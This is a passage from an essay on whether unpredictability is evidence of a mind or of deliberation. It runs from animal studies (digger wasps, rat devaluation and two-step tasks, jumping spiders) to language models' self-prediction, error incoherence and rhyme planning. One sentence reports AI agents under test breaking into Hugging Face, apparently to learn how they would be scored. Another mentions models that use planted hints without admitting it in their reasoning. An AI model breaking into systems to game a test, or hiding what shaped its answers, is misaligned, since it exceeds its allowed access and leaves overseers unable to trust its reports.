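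In the Peckhams' longest test, the rule "she will go in again" predicted the wasp's behaviour correctly seven times and incorrectly once. Its average error was small, but only the trial it got wrong could have shown that the wasp had noticed something. A low average error can therefore hide the behaviour that matters for the necessity claim.

G. P. Baerends also found that his wasps remembered a good deal. Each looked after several nests and began by visiting a nest without bringing a caterpillar. He changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that what the wasp found on this visit affected how many caterpillars she brought for the rest of that day, and even the next. A short rule such as "bring more if few are left" could describe this, as long as it takes into account what she found many hours earlier.

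Keijzer suspects that the forty repetitions persuade people because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which moving displays stopped looking alive once people could start them at will. If he is right, people deny that the wasp has a mind because it seems to be under someone's control, much as they attribute a mind to a computer when it freezes and they lose control of it.

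### When a mechanism is explanation enough

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one will explain it. Under this principle, which became known as Morgan's canon, we should prefer a fixed routine to forethought if both explain what the wasp does.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, objected to this principle after accepting it for years. He argued that if two explanations predict different behaviour, we should test which prediction is right, and the canon is at most advice about which result to expect. He thought it was good advice on Earth only because most minds here are fairly simple, and that it could mislead us about young children and perhaps chimpanzees. If the two explanations predict the same behaviour, the ordinary preference for simpler theories is enough. In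 the terms of the evidence claim, the canon is a recommendation about prior odds and cannot replace a likelihood ratio.

Critics of the philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that if his theory allowed mental representations in simple organisms, it couldn't rule them out in paper clips. According to *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), Fodor answered in 1986 by distinguishing properties of a stimulus that appear in laws of nature, such as the brightness of a light, from those that don't, such as being a crumpled shirt. A single-celled creature that swims towards light responds only to the first kind, whereas a person can pick out the crumpled shirts in a pile of laundry. Fodor proposed that mental representation begins with selective responses to the second kind.

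This view resembles the necessity claim because it implies that a thing has no representations if its responses follow by law from the physical properties of the stimulus. It doesn't imply the sufficiency claim, because a die's rolls don't follow from any stimulus, yet the die still lacks representations on this view since its rolls aren't a selective response to anything.

*Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* concludes that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments inconclusive. One difficulty is that a crumpled shirt can affect an observer only through light, texture and other properties that do obey laws, so a long enough description of those properties might explain the response without mentioning shirts. We would apparently need to know already whether an animal represents shirts before we could decide whether it is responding to the shirt or to a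 set of physical cues.

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett offered an earlier form of his unity condition that is easier to apply. Under this rule, behaviour is no evidence of thought if the same kind of stimulus triggers it every time. Bennett had once required variety in the animal's movements as well as in the stimuli, but modified this after a criticism by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. An animal that gives the same alarm call in response to dozens of different signs of danger therefore qualifies. In the opposite case, one kind of smell would lead an animal sometimes to run, sometimes to climb and sometimes to dig, and each would usually get it food. Bennett called this "just magic", because the animal would have no way to tell which movement to make. Varied behaviour is therefore evidence of thought only if it matches some variation in the animal's circumstances.

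He also considered an animal whose basic desires changed rapidly without any outward sign. Its behaviour would be "entirely unpredictable and therefore unexplainable", so nobody could infer from it what the animal believed or wanted. On his view, if an animal were this hard to predict, we would have no evidence that it had a mind.

Bennett's rule also has a weakness. Natural selection could have made the animal call in response to dozens of separate stimuli, each of which tended to accompany a predator. "It thinks there is a predator nearby" would then be our shortest description of the calls, but nothing inside the animal would connect its responses to those stimuli. Experimenters can test whether an animal is acting on a thought about a result by changing the result and seeing whether the action changes too.

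### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation is the classic experiment of this kind. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe its usual form:

1. *Train.* A rat learns to press two levers. The left one produces pellets of one flavour and the right one produces pellets of another.
2. *Spoil one reward.* Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness, so that the rat no longer wants it.
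3. *Test without reward.* The rat can press both levers again, but no pellets arrive.

The planning hypothesis is that the rat presses a lever because it expects a particular pellet and wants it, so it should press less on the lever that used to produce the spoiled flavour. The habit hypothesis is that rewards have strengthened each press directly, without leaving any record of which pellet followed. Nothing has happened at the levers since then to weaken either press, so the rat should press both equally.

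Two details of the design rule out other explanations. The rat gets no pellets during the test, because tasting the spoiled one could teach it to stop pressing that lever, and an animal acting only from habit could learn this too. The rat also has more than one lever, because with only one, a drop in pressing might mean that illness had made it less willing to press any lever.

Adams and Dickinson used a different control in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made one food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, using the earned food for one group and the free food for the other. In a test without food, rats pressed less if the earned food had been paired with illness. Both groups had been ill after eating a familiar food, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

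Suppose that 15 of 20 rats in a two-lever experiment prefer the lever whose reward has not been paired with illness. If all the rats were acting from habit and had no preference between the levers, 15 or more would choose that lever only about 2 per cent of the time. The experiment can therefore provide good evidence of planning, even if the rats are never hard to predict. Before the illness, rats that plan and rats that act from habit press the levers in the same way, so they are equally easy to predict. Afterwards, an observer who knows which rats plan can still predict both kinds.

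Akam and colleagues note that new actions are at first sensitive to devaluation but can lose this sensitivity with extensive training under suitable conditions. A rat that keeps pressing for a food it no longer wants may have used planning to make the same press weeks earlier. Finding that an action is now a habit therefore shows very little about whether the animal can deliberate.

### The two-step task

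Devaluation allows only a brief test, because rats eventually stop pressing a lever that produces nothing. To study planning over hundreds of choices, researchers turned to a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues had designed for people. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version, in which a person first chooses between two pictures. Each picture usually leads to its own second stage, but 30 per cent of the time it leads to the other picture's stage. At the second stage, the person chooses again and may win money, with chances that drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

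*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes a version for rats. The rat chooses between two ports, A and B, by poking its nose into one. Choosing A makes a port on the left available 80 per cent of the time and a port on the right 20 per cent of the time, and choosing B does the opposite. The rat then pokes into whichever of these outcome ports is available and may get water. At any moment, one outcome port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable intervals.

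The informative trials are the ones with an unusual result. Suppose that the rat chooses A, the right port opens instead of the left, and the rat finds water there. A rat that repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again. A rat that knows how the ports are connected will choose B, because B is the usual way to reach the right port. The two strategies are:

| Last trial | Repeating what was rewarded | Model-based choice |
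|---|---|---|
| Usual port, water | Same choice | Same choice |
| Usual port, no water | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual port, water | Same choice | Switch |
| Unusual port, no water | Switch | Same choice |

These are tendencies, so researchers look for the pattern over many trials. These rats gain nothing by being unpredictable, unlike rats that have to beat a computer.

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, presented this task as the first in which an animal makes many planned choices in one session. Their rats mostly showed the model-based pattern. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that the rats made fewer model-based choices when the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence either the dorsal hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, or the orbitofrontal cortex, which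 is behind the eyes.

These effects are hard to interpret. Damage to the hippocampus has little effect on whether rats pass devaluation tests, so the two experiments may not measure the same ability. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* also concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex uses information about value to learn from results. Silencing it could therefore disturb the pattern without affecting the comparison a rat makes before it chooses.

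### Habits that imitate plans

Akam and colleagues showed that the model-based pattern can appear without planning. They simulated several strategies on the original task and on a simplified version much like the one for rats. In the original, a simulated planner won 55.7 per cent of the time and a simple habit learner 55.8 per cent, so planning brought no advantage. Planning helped more in the simplified version, where the planner won 64.9 per cent of the time and the habit learner 59.4 per cent, but that version also makes some habits look like planning.

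One statistical problem is that a habit learner can look like a planner. When it strongly prefers one port, that port is more likely than usual to be the correct choice. Correct choices more often lead to the usual port with water or the unusual port without it, and a planner repeats its choice after either result. The habit learner also tends to repeat its choice after these results, but only because its preference was already strong. Akam and colleagues found that the analysis can remove this effect by accounting for whether each choice was correct at the time.

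The other problem is harder to correct. A heavily trained rat could learn four rules:

- Water on the left: choose A.
- No water on the left: choose B.
- Water on the right: choose B.
- No water on the right: choose A.

These rules reproduce every entry in the model-based column above. Between swaps, a rat that followed them would choose correctly 80 per cent of the time and get water on about 61 per cent of trials, compared with 68 per cent for a rat that always knew which side was better. Together they count as a simple rule in the sense used for the necessity claim, because they go directly from the last result to the next choice. An observer can distinguish a rat following them from a planner by checking whether several trials before the last one also affect its choices, as they would for a planner.

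A more sophisticated habit passes even that test. A simulated animal with this habit keeps a running estimate of which side is better, and always chooses A when the left seems better and B when the right does. It does as well as the planner, and the influence of earlier trials fades in the same gradual way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models to the simulated animals' choices. An animal like this would have something close to a belief about the ports, and so a mind in the broad sense, but it wouldn't compare the results of possible actions before choosing.

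The rats in these experiments were trained extensively, so they had plenty of time to form such habits. Silencing the hippocampus doesn't settle whether they did, because a rat might also need it to keep track of which side was better. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a better test, in which the connections between first choices and second steps sometimes reverse as well. If A starts leading mostly to the right, the rule "when water is on the left, choose A" fails, so no fixed set of such rules will keep working. The paper also notes that people who have practised the two-step task extensively still show the model-based pattern while attending to a second task. This suggests that they have turned their plans into habits, because a second task normally disrupts planning.

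The two-step task can also miss planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) tested people with and without damage to part of the frontal lobes. The damage made people plan less far ahead in a board game where the aim is to get four in a row. But the two-step task gave no evidence of model-based planning in any group, including the healthy one. If healthy people can fail to show the pattern, its absence in an animal is weak evidence that the animal cannot plan.

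### Spiders that choose a route in advance

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. Tarsitano and Jackson reported in 1997 that these spiders can tell a detour that leads to prey from one that doesn't. From a raised starting point, a spider could see the prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To take either route, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. The spiders chose the correct route more often than they would have by chance.

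This contradicts the simplest rule, "walk towards the prey while you can see it". The spider must have retained something from what it saw at the start. But it might not have compared the two routes. It could have traced a path back from the prey with its eyes, reversed whenever its gaze reached a gap, and then headed for wherever its gaze ended up. Later work by Tarsitano and Andrew makes this a serious possibility, since their spiders looked more at a complete route than at one with a gap. A spider using that method would choose its route before setting out, which is a kind of planning, but it would not deliberate as defined here. Giving the spider two complete routes of very different lengths would better test whether it compares them.

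### Pauses at choice points

The evidence for planning so far has come from which option an animal takes, but rats also provide evidence just before they choose. At a fork in a maze, a rat sometimes stops and turns its head back and forth between the paths. Psychologists have called this *vicarious trial and error* since the 1930s, when Karl Muenzinger and Edward Tolman studied it. Tolman thought the rat was trying out each option in its mind.

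The pauses occur in situations where one would expect an animal to need to think. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists early learning, small differences between the rewards, changes in which option is rewarded, and conflicting evidence as such situations. The pauses disappear when a simple procedure is enough, such as always turning left at a particular cue.

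Tolman divided learning into three phases, which *The hippocampus and exploration* summarises. For each phase, the table adds an example of how often a rat might choose correctly and the resulting error for an observer who knows the correct path.

| Phase | Correct choices (example) | Error per choice | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 50% | 1 bit | None |
| Improvement | 80% | 0.72 bits | Many |
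| Mastery | 100% | 0 bits | None |

The rat becomes steadily easier to predict, while its pauses first increase and then stop. If the pauses are a sign of deliberation, an observer who relied on predictive difficulty would be most confident that the rat was deliberating in the first phase, when it was not. The observer would correctly judge that the rat was not deliberating in the third phase, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that it never had.

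Recordings from the hippocampus give a better idea of what happens during a pause. Its place cells fire when a rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate the rat's location from which cells are active. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that while a rat paused at a choice point, the decoded location moved ahead of the animal, down one path and then the other. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, note that these "forward sweeps" appear early in learning and disappear soon after, much as the pauses do.

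Redish reviewed this research in 2016 and proposed that the pausing rat is imagining the results of its options before choosing. Some experiments that interfere with the hippocampus support a connection between that region and the pausing. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, tested rats in a maze where the reward kept moving. Healthy rats paused more before they had found the new location than afterwards. Rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately and paused less before finding the reward. Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues, in *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, traced the effect to the upper part of the hippocampus. The evidence from simpler tasks, in which rats choose between visual patterns, is mixed.

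Redish and Brendan Hasz also studied pauses in a two-step task for rats. Their original abstract misstated one of the results, which Hasz and Redish (2018) corrected in *Corrigendum*. At the first choice point, rats paused less as they repeated the same choice. At the second, repetition made no difference, and rats paused more only after an unexpected transition. Surprise prompted the rat to pause there, but an experimenter who had programmed the transition would have known it was coming. The rat may therefore have been deliberating when nothing had surprised the observer.

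The pauses are still only indirect evidence of deliberation. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* warns that they may be related to deliberation but not identical to it. A rat that turns its head may be gathering more information from its surroundings. Forward sweeps make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the rat could be remembering the two paths without using those memories to choose. To establish deliberation, researchers would need to show that the rat evaluates what each sweep represents, and that changing the evaluation changes the choice. The ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, is also implicated in the pauses, so it is a good place to look for the evaluation.

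Even that would leave the question of experience open. *From Focused Thought to Reveries* describes a memory system for a robot that could make such a choice. When the robot looks left, its memory replays the places along the left path. When it looks right, the memory replays a sequence that ends at the goal, so the robot goes right. This is close to the process Redish attributes to rats, but judging whether the robot would feel anything requires other evidence, such as the markers of sentience that researchers look for in animals.

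## Measurements of predictability in AI systems

Researchers can return a language model to exactly the same state thousands of times, record everything that happens inside it, and change one part of the computation to see what follows, which they can't do with a rat. They can therefore measure how predictable a model is and sometimes find out where the unpredictability comes from.

### How a model picks its next token

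A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, a neural network takes in all the text so far and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on a setting called the temperature, T:

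probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. An observer who knows the scores and the temperature would face these entropies:

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 100%, almost 0%, almost 0% | Close to 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.64 bits |
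| 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 1.47 bits |

As the temperature rises further, the three tokens approach equal probability and the entropy approaches 1.58 bits.

The network produces the same scores in every row. If it has beliefs or compares options, it must do so while computing the scores, before the temperature has any effect. Raising the temperature therefore makes the next token harder to predict without making it more likely that a mind produced the scores. Over a longer passage, the temperature affects the computation indirectly, because the network continues from whichever token the software picked.

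Low temperature makes a model's output predictable only to someone who can run the model. A reader without a copy may have no idea what it will write at a temperature of zero, just as a spectator can't foresee a chess engine's moves. The randomness at higher temperatures also depends on the observer, since it usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, and someone with the model and the seed could in principle reproduce the same output.

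### Predicting success and predicting words

People who use a model often care more about whether it will do a task correctly than about its exact words. Average test scores do little to help them predict this. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on questions from a mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this figure would predict the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest.

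Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. For example, ten simple sums are harder to get completely right than one, but require no more mathematical ability. The researchers then used the results of 15 models to estimate each model's abilities on the same scales.

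The simplest forecast compares a model's ability levels with a question's demands. If the levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and the demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues made more precise forecasts by training a statistical model on the ratings. These forecasts were better than those of predictors that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. In later work by other researchers, *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions, which reduces the computation needed to evaluate a model.

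Predicting whether a model will succeed at a task is different from predicting what it will write. Suppose an observer knows the answer to a question with four options and correctly gives the model a 90 per cent chance of choosing that answer. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, the observer's error is 0.63 bits, the same as for the animal that went to the food in nine of ten trials. But if the task is to write a poem, knowing that the model has a 90 per cent chance of writing an acceptable one leaves nearly all the words unknown. The observer is like Yudkowsky watching Kasparov, confident of the result but unable to predict the moves.

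A forecast of failure gives even less information about the output, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. A reliable forecast of success is also only weak evidence that a system has goals. Pocket calculators succeed more reliably than any language model, and we can predict this from a simple description of how they work.

### Models that predict themselves

Predicting what a model will write is harder, and the model itself may be best placed to do it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence, and asked about a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character. The model had to answer at once, so it could not write out the reply first.

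Untrained models did little better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and then tested both on new sets of prompts:

| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
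|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

The advantage appeared in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples wouldn't have removed it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

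In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from another model. The training included no examples of questions about its new behaviour. Its predictions still matched its new replies 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for its old ones.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves by working out the reply internally and then reading off its second character. This would explain why they failed when the reply was long. For example, they could not predict the sentiment of a film review or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also predicted no better than another model whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

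In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) pointed out a problem with comparing two quite different models. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and this alone could make it a better predictor of its own behaviour. Similarly, a woman's identical twin might predict her dinner order better than a stranger could, without any access to her thoughts.

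Their own experiments covered 21 models, including some that differed only in the random seed used to start training. None had been trained by the researchers to predict itself. The researchers asked the models questions such as which of two sentences is better English, then compared the answers with the probabilities that each model gave to the sentences. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage after allowing for similarity between models.

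A model should have no special way of knowing its own temperature setting. The temperature affects the scores only after the network has computed them, so the network can detect it only from the text already written, which anyone else can read. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models'.

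More recent results also conflict. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted their own replies better than other models predicted them, even without special training (p = 0.021). One task was to predict a particular word in the reply, such as the seventh. But the study compared each model with the average of quite different models, so the objection about similarity still applies.

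They also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. These predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. Like Lloyd's example of lunches with his wife, this result suggests that an approximate prediction can take less effort than the decision itself.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour and found large gaps between the models' answers and what they actually did. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately whether the addition would change their answers, both models said no.

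Training improved the models' scores, but often by teaching them patterns that also applied to other models. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could, although another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. Zeng and colleagues concluded that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

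### What self-prediction could say about a mind

Even if some models can predict themselves better than any outsider can, that alone would be weak evidence of a mind, because much simpler devices can have a far greater advantage. For example, a secure pseudo-random number generator could be given a "preview" button that displays its next number before it is output. The generator would then predict itself far better than any ordinary outsider could, but only because it stores the seed.

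Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a system to have privileged access and also to represent its own states as states, for example by representing that it guessed an answer. Self-simulation wouldn't meet the second condition, because a model could run its usual computation and report a property of the result without representing anything about the computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but concludes that this does not show any explicit awareness of how they work.

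Another kind of evidence comes from experiments in which a model reports that researchers have altered its internal activity. To test this evidence, Singh and colleagues also gave four models trials that used only the wording of the prompt to push them towards a particular idea. The models often reported such alterations in these trials too, so their reports may mean only that something was unusual, whatever the cause.

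Self-prediction matters more indirectly, because it affects how far to trust models' reports about themselves. Chatbots often make statements about feelings or wishes, and people have good reason to suspect that these merely imitate human writing. The statements would be better evidence of the states they describe if researchers could show that they depend on those states. Binder and colleagues raise this possibility, but reporting the second character of a reply is very different from reporting a wish.

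### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If this resembles deliberation, researchers can test whether more of it makes a model harder to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come close to doing so. They gave models the same question many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

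Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. A model that always makes the same mistake has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

The table applies a squared-error version of this formula to three imaginary models that each answer a question ten times. The correct answer is A. The last column gives the average error, in bits, of an observer who knows how often each model gives each answer.

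| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherent share of error | Predictive difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% | 1.92 bits |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% | 0.47 bits |

The third model's errors are the most incoherent, but it is much easier to predict than the second. It makes few mistakes, and nearly all of its remaining error is variance. A rise in the incoherent share of error therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has become harder to predict.

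Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released in 2025, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about how a model would act in safety-relevant situations. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

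That could be because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more varied mistakes. The researchers therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Since the accuracy was similar, the answers probably varied more and so were harder to predict. For some of the safety questions, the researchers removed the answer options and found that the replies also varied more in meaning as the reasoning got longer.

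By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced the incoherent share of their errors, except in Sonnet 4. This is the better test of whether reasoning causes unpredictability because the researchers controlled the budget. In the other comparisons, a model might have reasoned for longer because the attempt was going badly, just as rats pause more when the evidence conflicts.

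Longer reasoning could also make answers more varied for a reason unrelated to deliberation. Each token involves a random choice, and small differences can build up. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of a slip that changed the answer, the chance of at least one slip would be about 10 per cent after 10 steps and 63 per cent after 100. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates this way unless something corrects it. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as it would for any random error.

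The length of the written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of what determined the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned using them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. On the easier questions, the incoherent share of their errors also fell. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so the incoherent share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. A larger model could therefore be both more incoherent by this measure and easier to predict.

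Hägele and colleagues therefore think that advanced systems are more likely to fail by accident than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. They add that their tasks had clear correct answers, and that bias could dominate if developers trained a system towards a badly chosen objective. A system that switched between several goals would also look incoherent by their measure, much as a model with one fixed goal poorly fitted the triangle that changed balloons. Few people had foreseen that AI agents OpenAI was testing would break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test would score them, which makes the attack intelligible.

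### Rhymes chosen in advance

Evidence from inside a model can show more directly whether it plans. The best-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model had to write a second line that rhymed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, in which a model writes one word after another and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line, from planning, in which it chooses the rhyme first and writes a line that leads up to it. Both methods could produce the same line, so a reader couldn't tell which one the model had used.

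Lindsey and colleagues found that internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. They could change how the second line ended by suppressing these features and activating those for another word. This test resembles experiments that make a rat's food reward unappealing to see whether the rat's behavior changes.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, in which a representation counts as a plan only if it helps cause both a later word and the words that prepare for it. For example, some models represent the word "accountant" early enough to make them write "an" instead of "a". The evidence for planning is weaker in rhymes, which require preparation over a longer distance.

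*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a test of planning in Qwen3 models. The researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme as it wrote a line, kept the middle of that line, then removed the steering and let the model finish. If the middle had set up the new rhyme, the model should have ended with it, but in nearly 60 per cent of cases it returned to the original rhyme. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully. The larger models had evidently chosen a rhyme early but done little to prepare for it.

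A model can also represent a future word without using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Nicole Ma and Nick Rui trained simple classifiers to identify the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the end of the first line of a couplet. This worked in all three model families they tested, and more easily in the larger models. But when they swapped internal states between couplets, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information to choose its rhyme. It is likewise uncertain whether rats use the information in their forward sweeps.

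Whether researchers find planning also depends on which models they test and what they count as a plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that changing the model's state at the end of the first line had no effect on the rhyme in any of seven configurations, apparently because the models chose the rhyme only when they reached it. The paper describes the original finding as "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because it estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it tested. Signs of planning tend to increase with model size, so results from small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

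Choosing a rhyme in advance does not amount to deliberation. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the model may have chosen one because it was more strongly associated with carrots, without comparing the lines each would lead to. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat planning a sequence of actions and assigning expected values to the available actions as separate capacities. They consider it an open question how far systems built on language models can reason about what would happen if things were different.

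The experiments on rhymes also show how little predictive difficulty can reveal about planning. Suppose a reader considers "rabbit" and "habit" equally likely to end the line. The reader faces 1 bit of uncertainty whether the model chose the word before starting the line or chooses it only on reaching the end. A researcher who can read the model's internal state could predict the word before the line begins in the first case, but may have to wait until the last moment in the second.

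## Predictable people and the concept of a person

We don't know whether any language model deliberates, but people certainly do sometimes, so they are a good test of the necessity claim. That claim is false if a simple rule can predict someone who is deliberating. Researchers have measured how well we can predict where people go, which button they press and how they answer a survey. Some of the best-known figures are less impressive than they sound.

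### Where people go

One such figure appears in the title of Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), an article about *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010). *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* analysed three months of mobile-phone records from 45,000 people. Each call record showed the nearest phone tower, which placed the caller within an area of about three square kilometres.

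If a typical person had moved at random among the places they visited, each hour would have carried about 6 bits of uncertainty, as with 64 equally likely places. The researchers estimated that the real figure was about 0.8 bits, once they took account of the order of the visits and how long each one lasted. They then calculated Π, the largest share of hours for which any method could predict the location correctly, from the equation

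S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

S is the entropy of the person's movements, N is the number of places, and H(Π) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Π. With 64 places and a Π of 0.93, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.42 bits, which add up to about 0.8.

So 93 per cent is a ceiling, and the researchers did not try to reach it. They found that people were in their usual place for that hour of the week about 70 per cent of the time, rising to 90 per cent at night. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a limit of 88 per cent for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models based on people's previous locations reached 87 per cent on one type of travel record.

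Most of this success comes from people staying put. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) tracked 604 participants in a Danish study. At a scale similar to that of the phone records, predicting that people would stay where they were was right 88.3 per cent of the time, against a ceiling of 95.5 per cent. When the researchers asked only where people would go next, the ceiling fell to 71.1 per cent, and a forecast based on the person's current place was right 39.8 per cent of the time. The ceilings are also uncertain. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the usual method tends to overestimate entropy, which would make people look less predictable than they are.

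The very simple rule "They will stay where they are" can predict where people will be, but its success is no evidence that people don't deliberate. The rule holds while they sleep or sit at their desks and fails when they leave, which is when they are most likely to have just decided something.

### Which button they press

Predictions from brain activity seem more threatening because they can come before the person is aware of having decided. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) describes an experiment in which people in a scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters changed on a screen twice a second, and afterwards the participants reported which letter had been showing when they made up their minds. Patterns of activity in two brain regions carried information about the choice up to 10 seconds before that moment.

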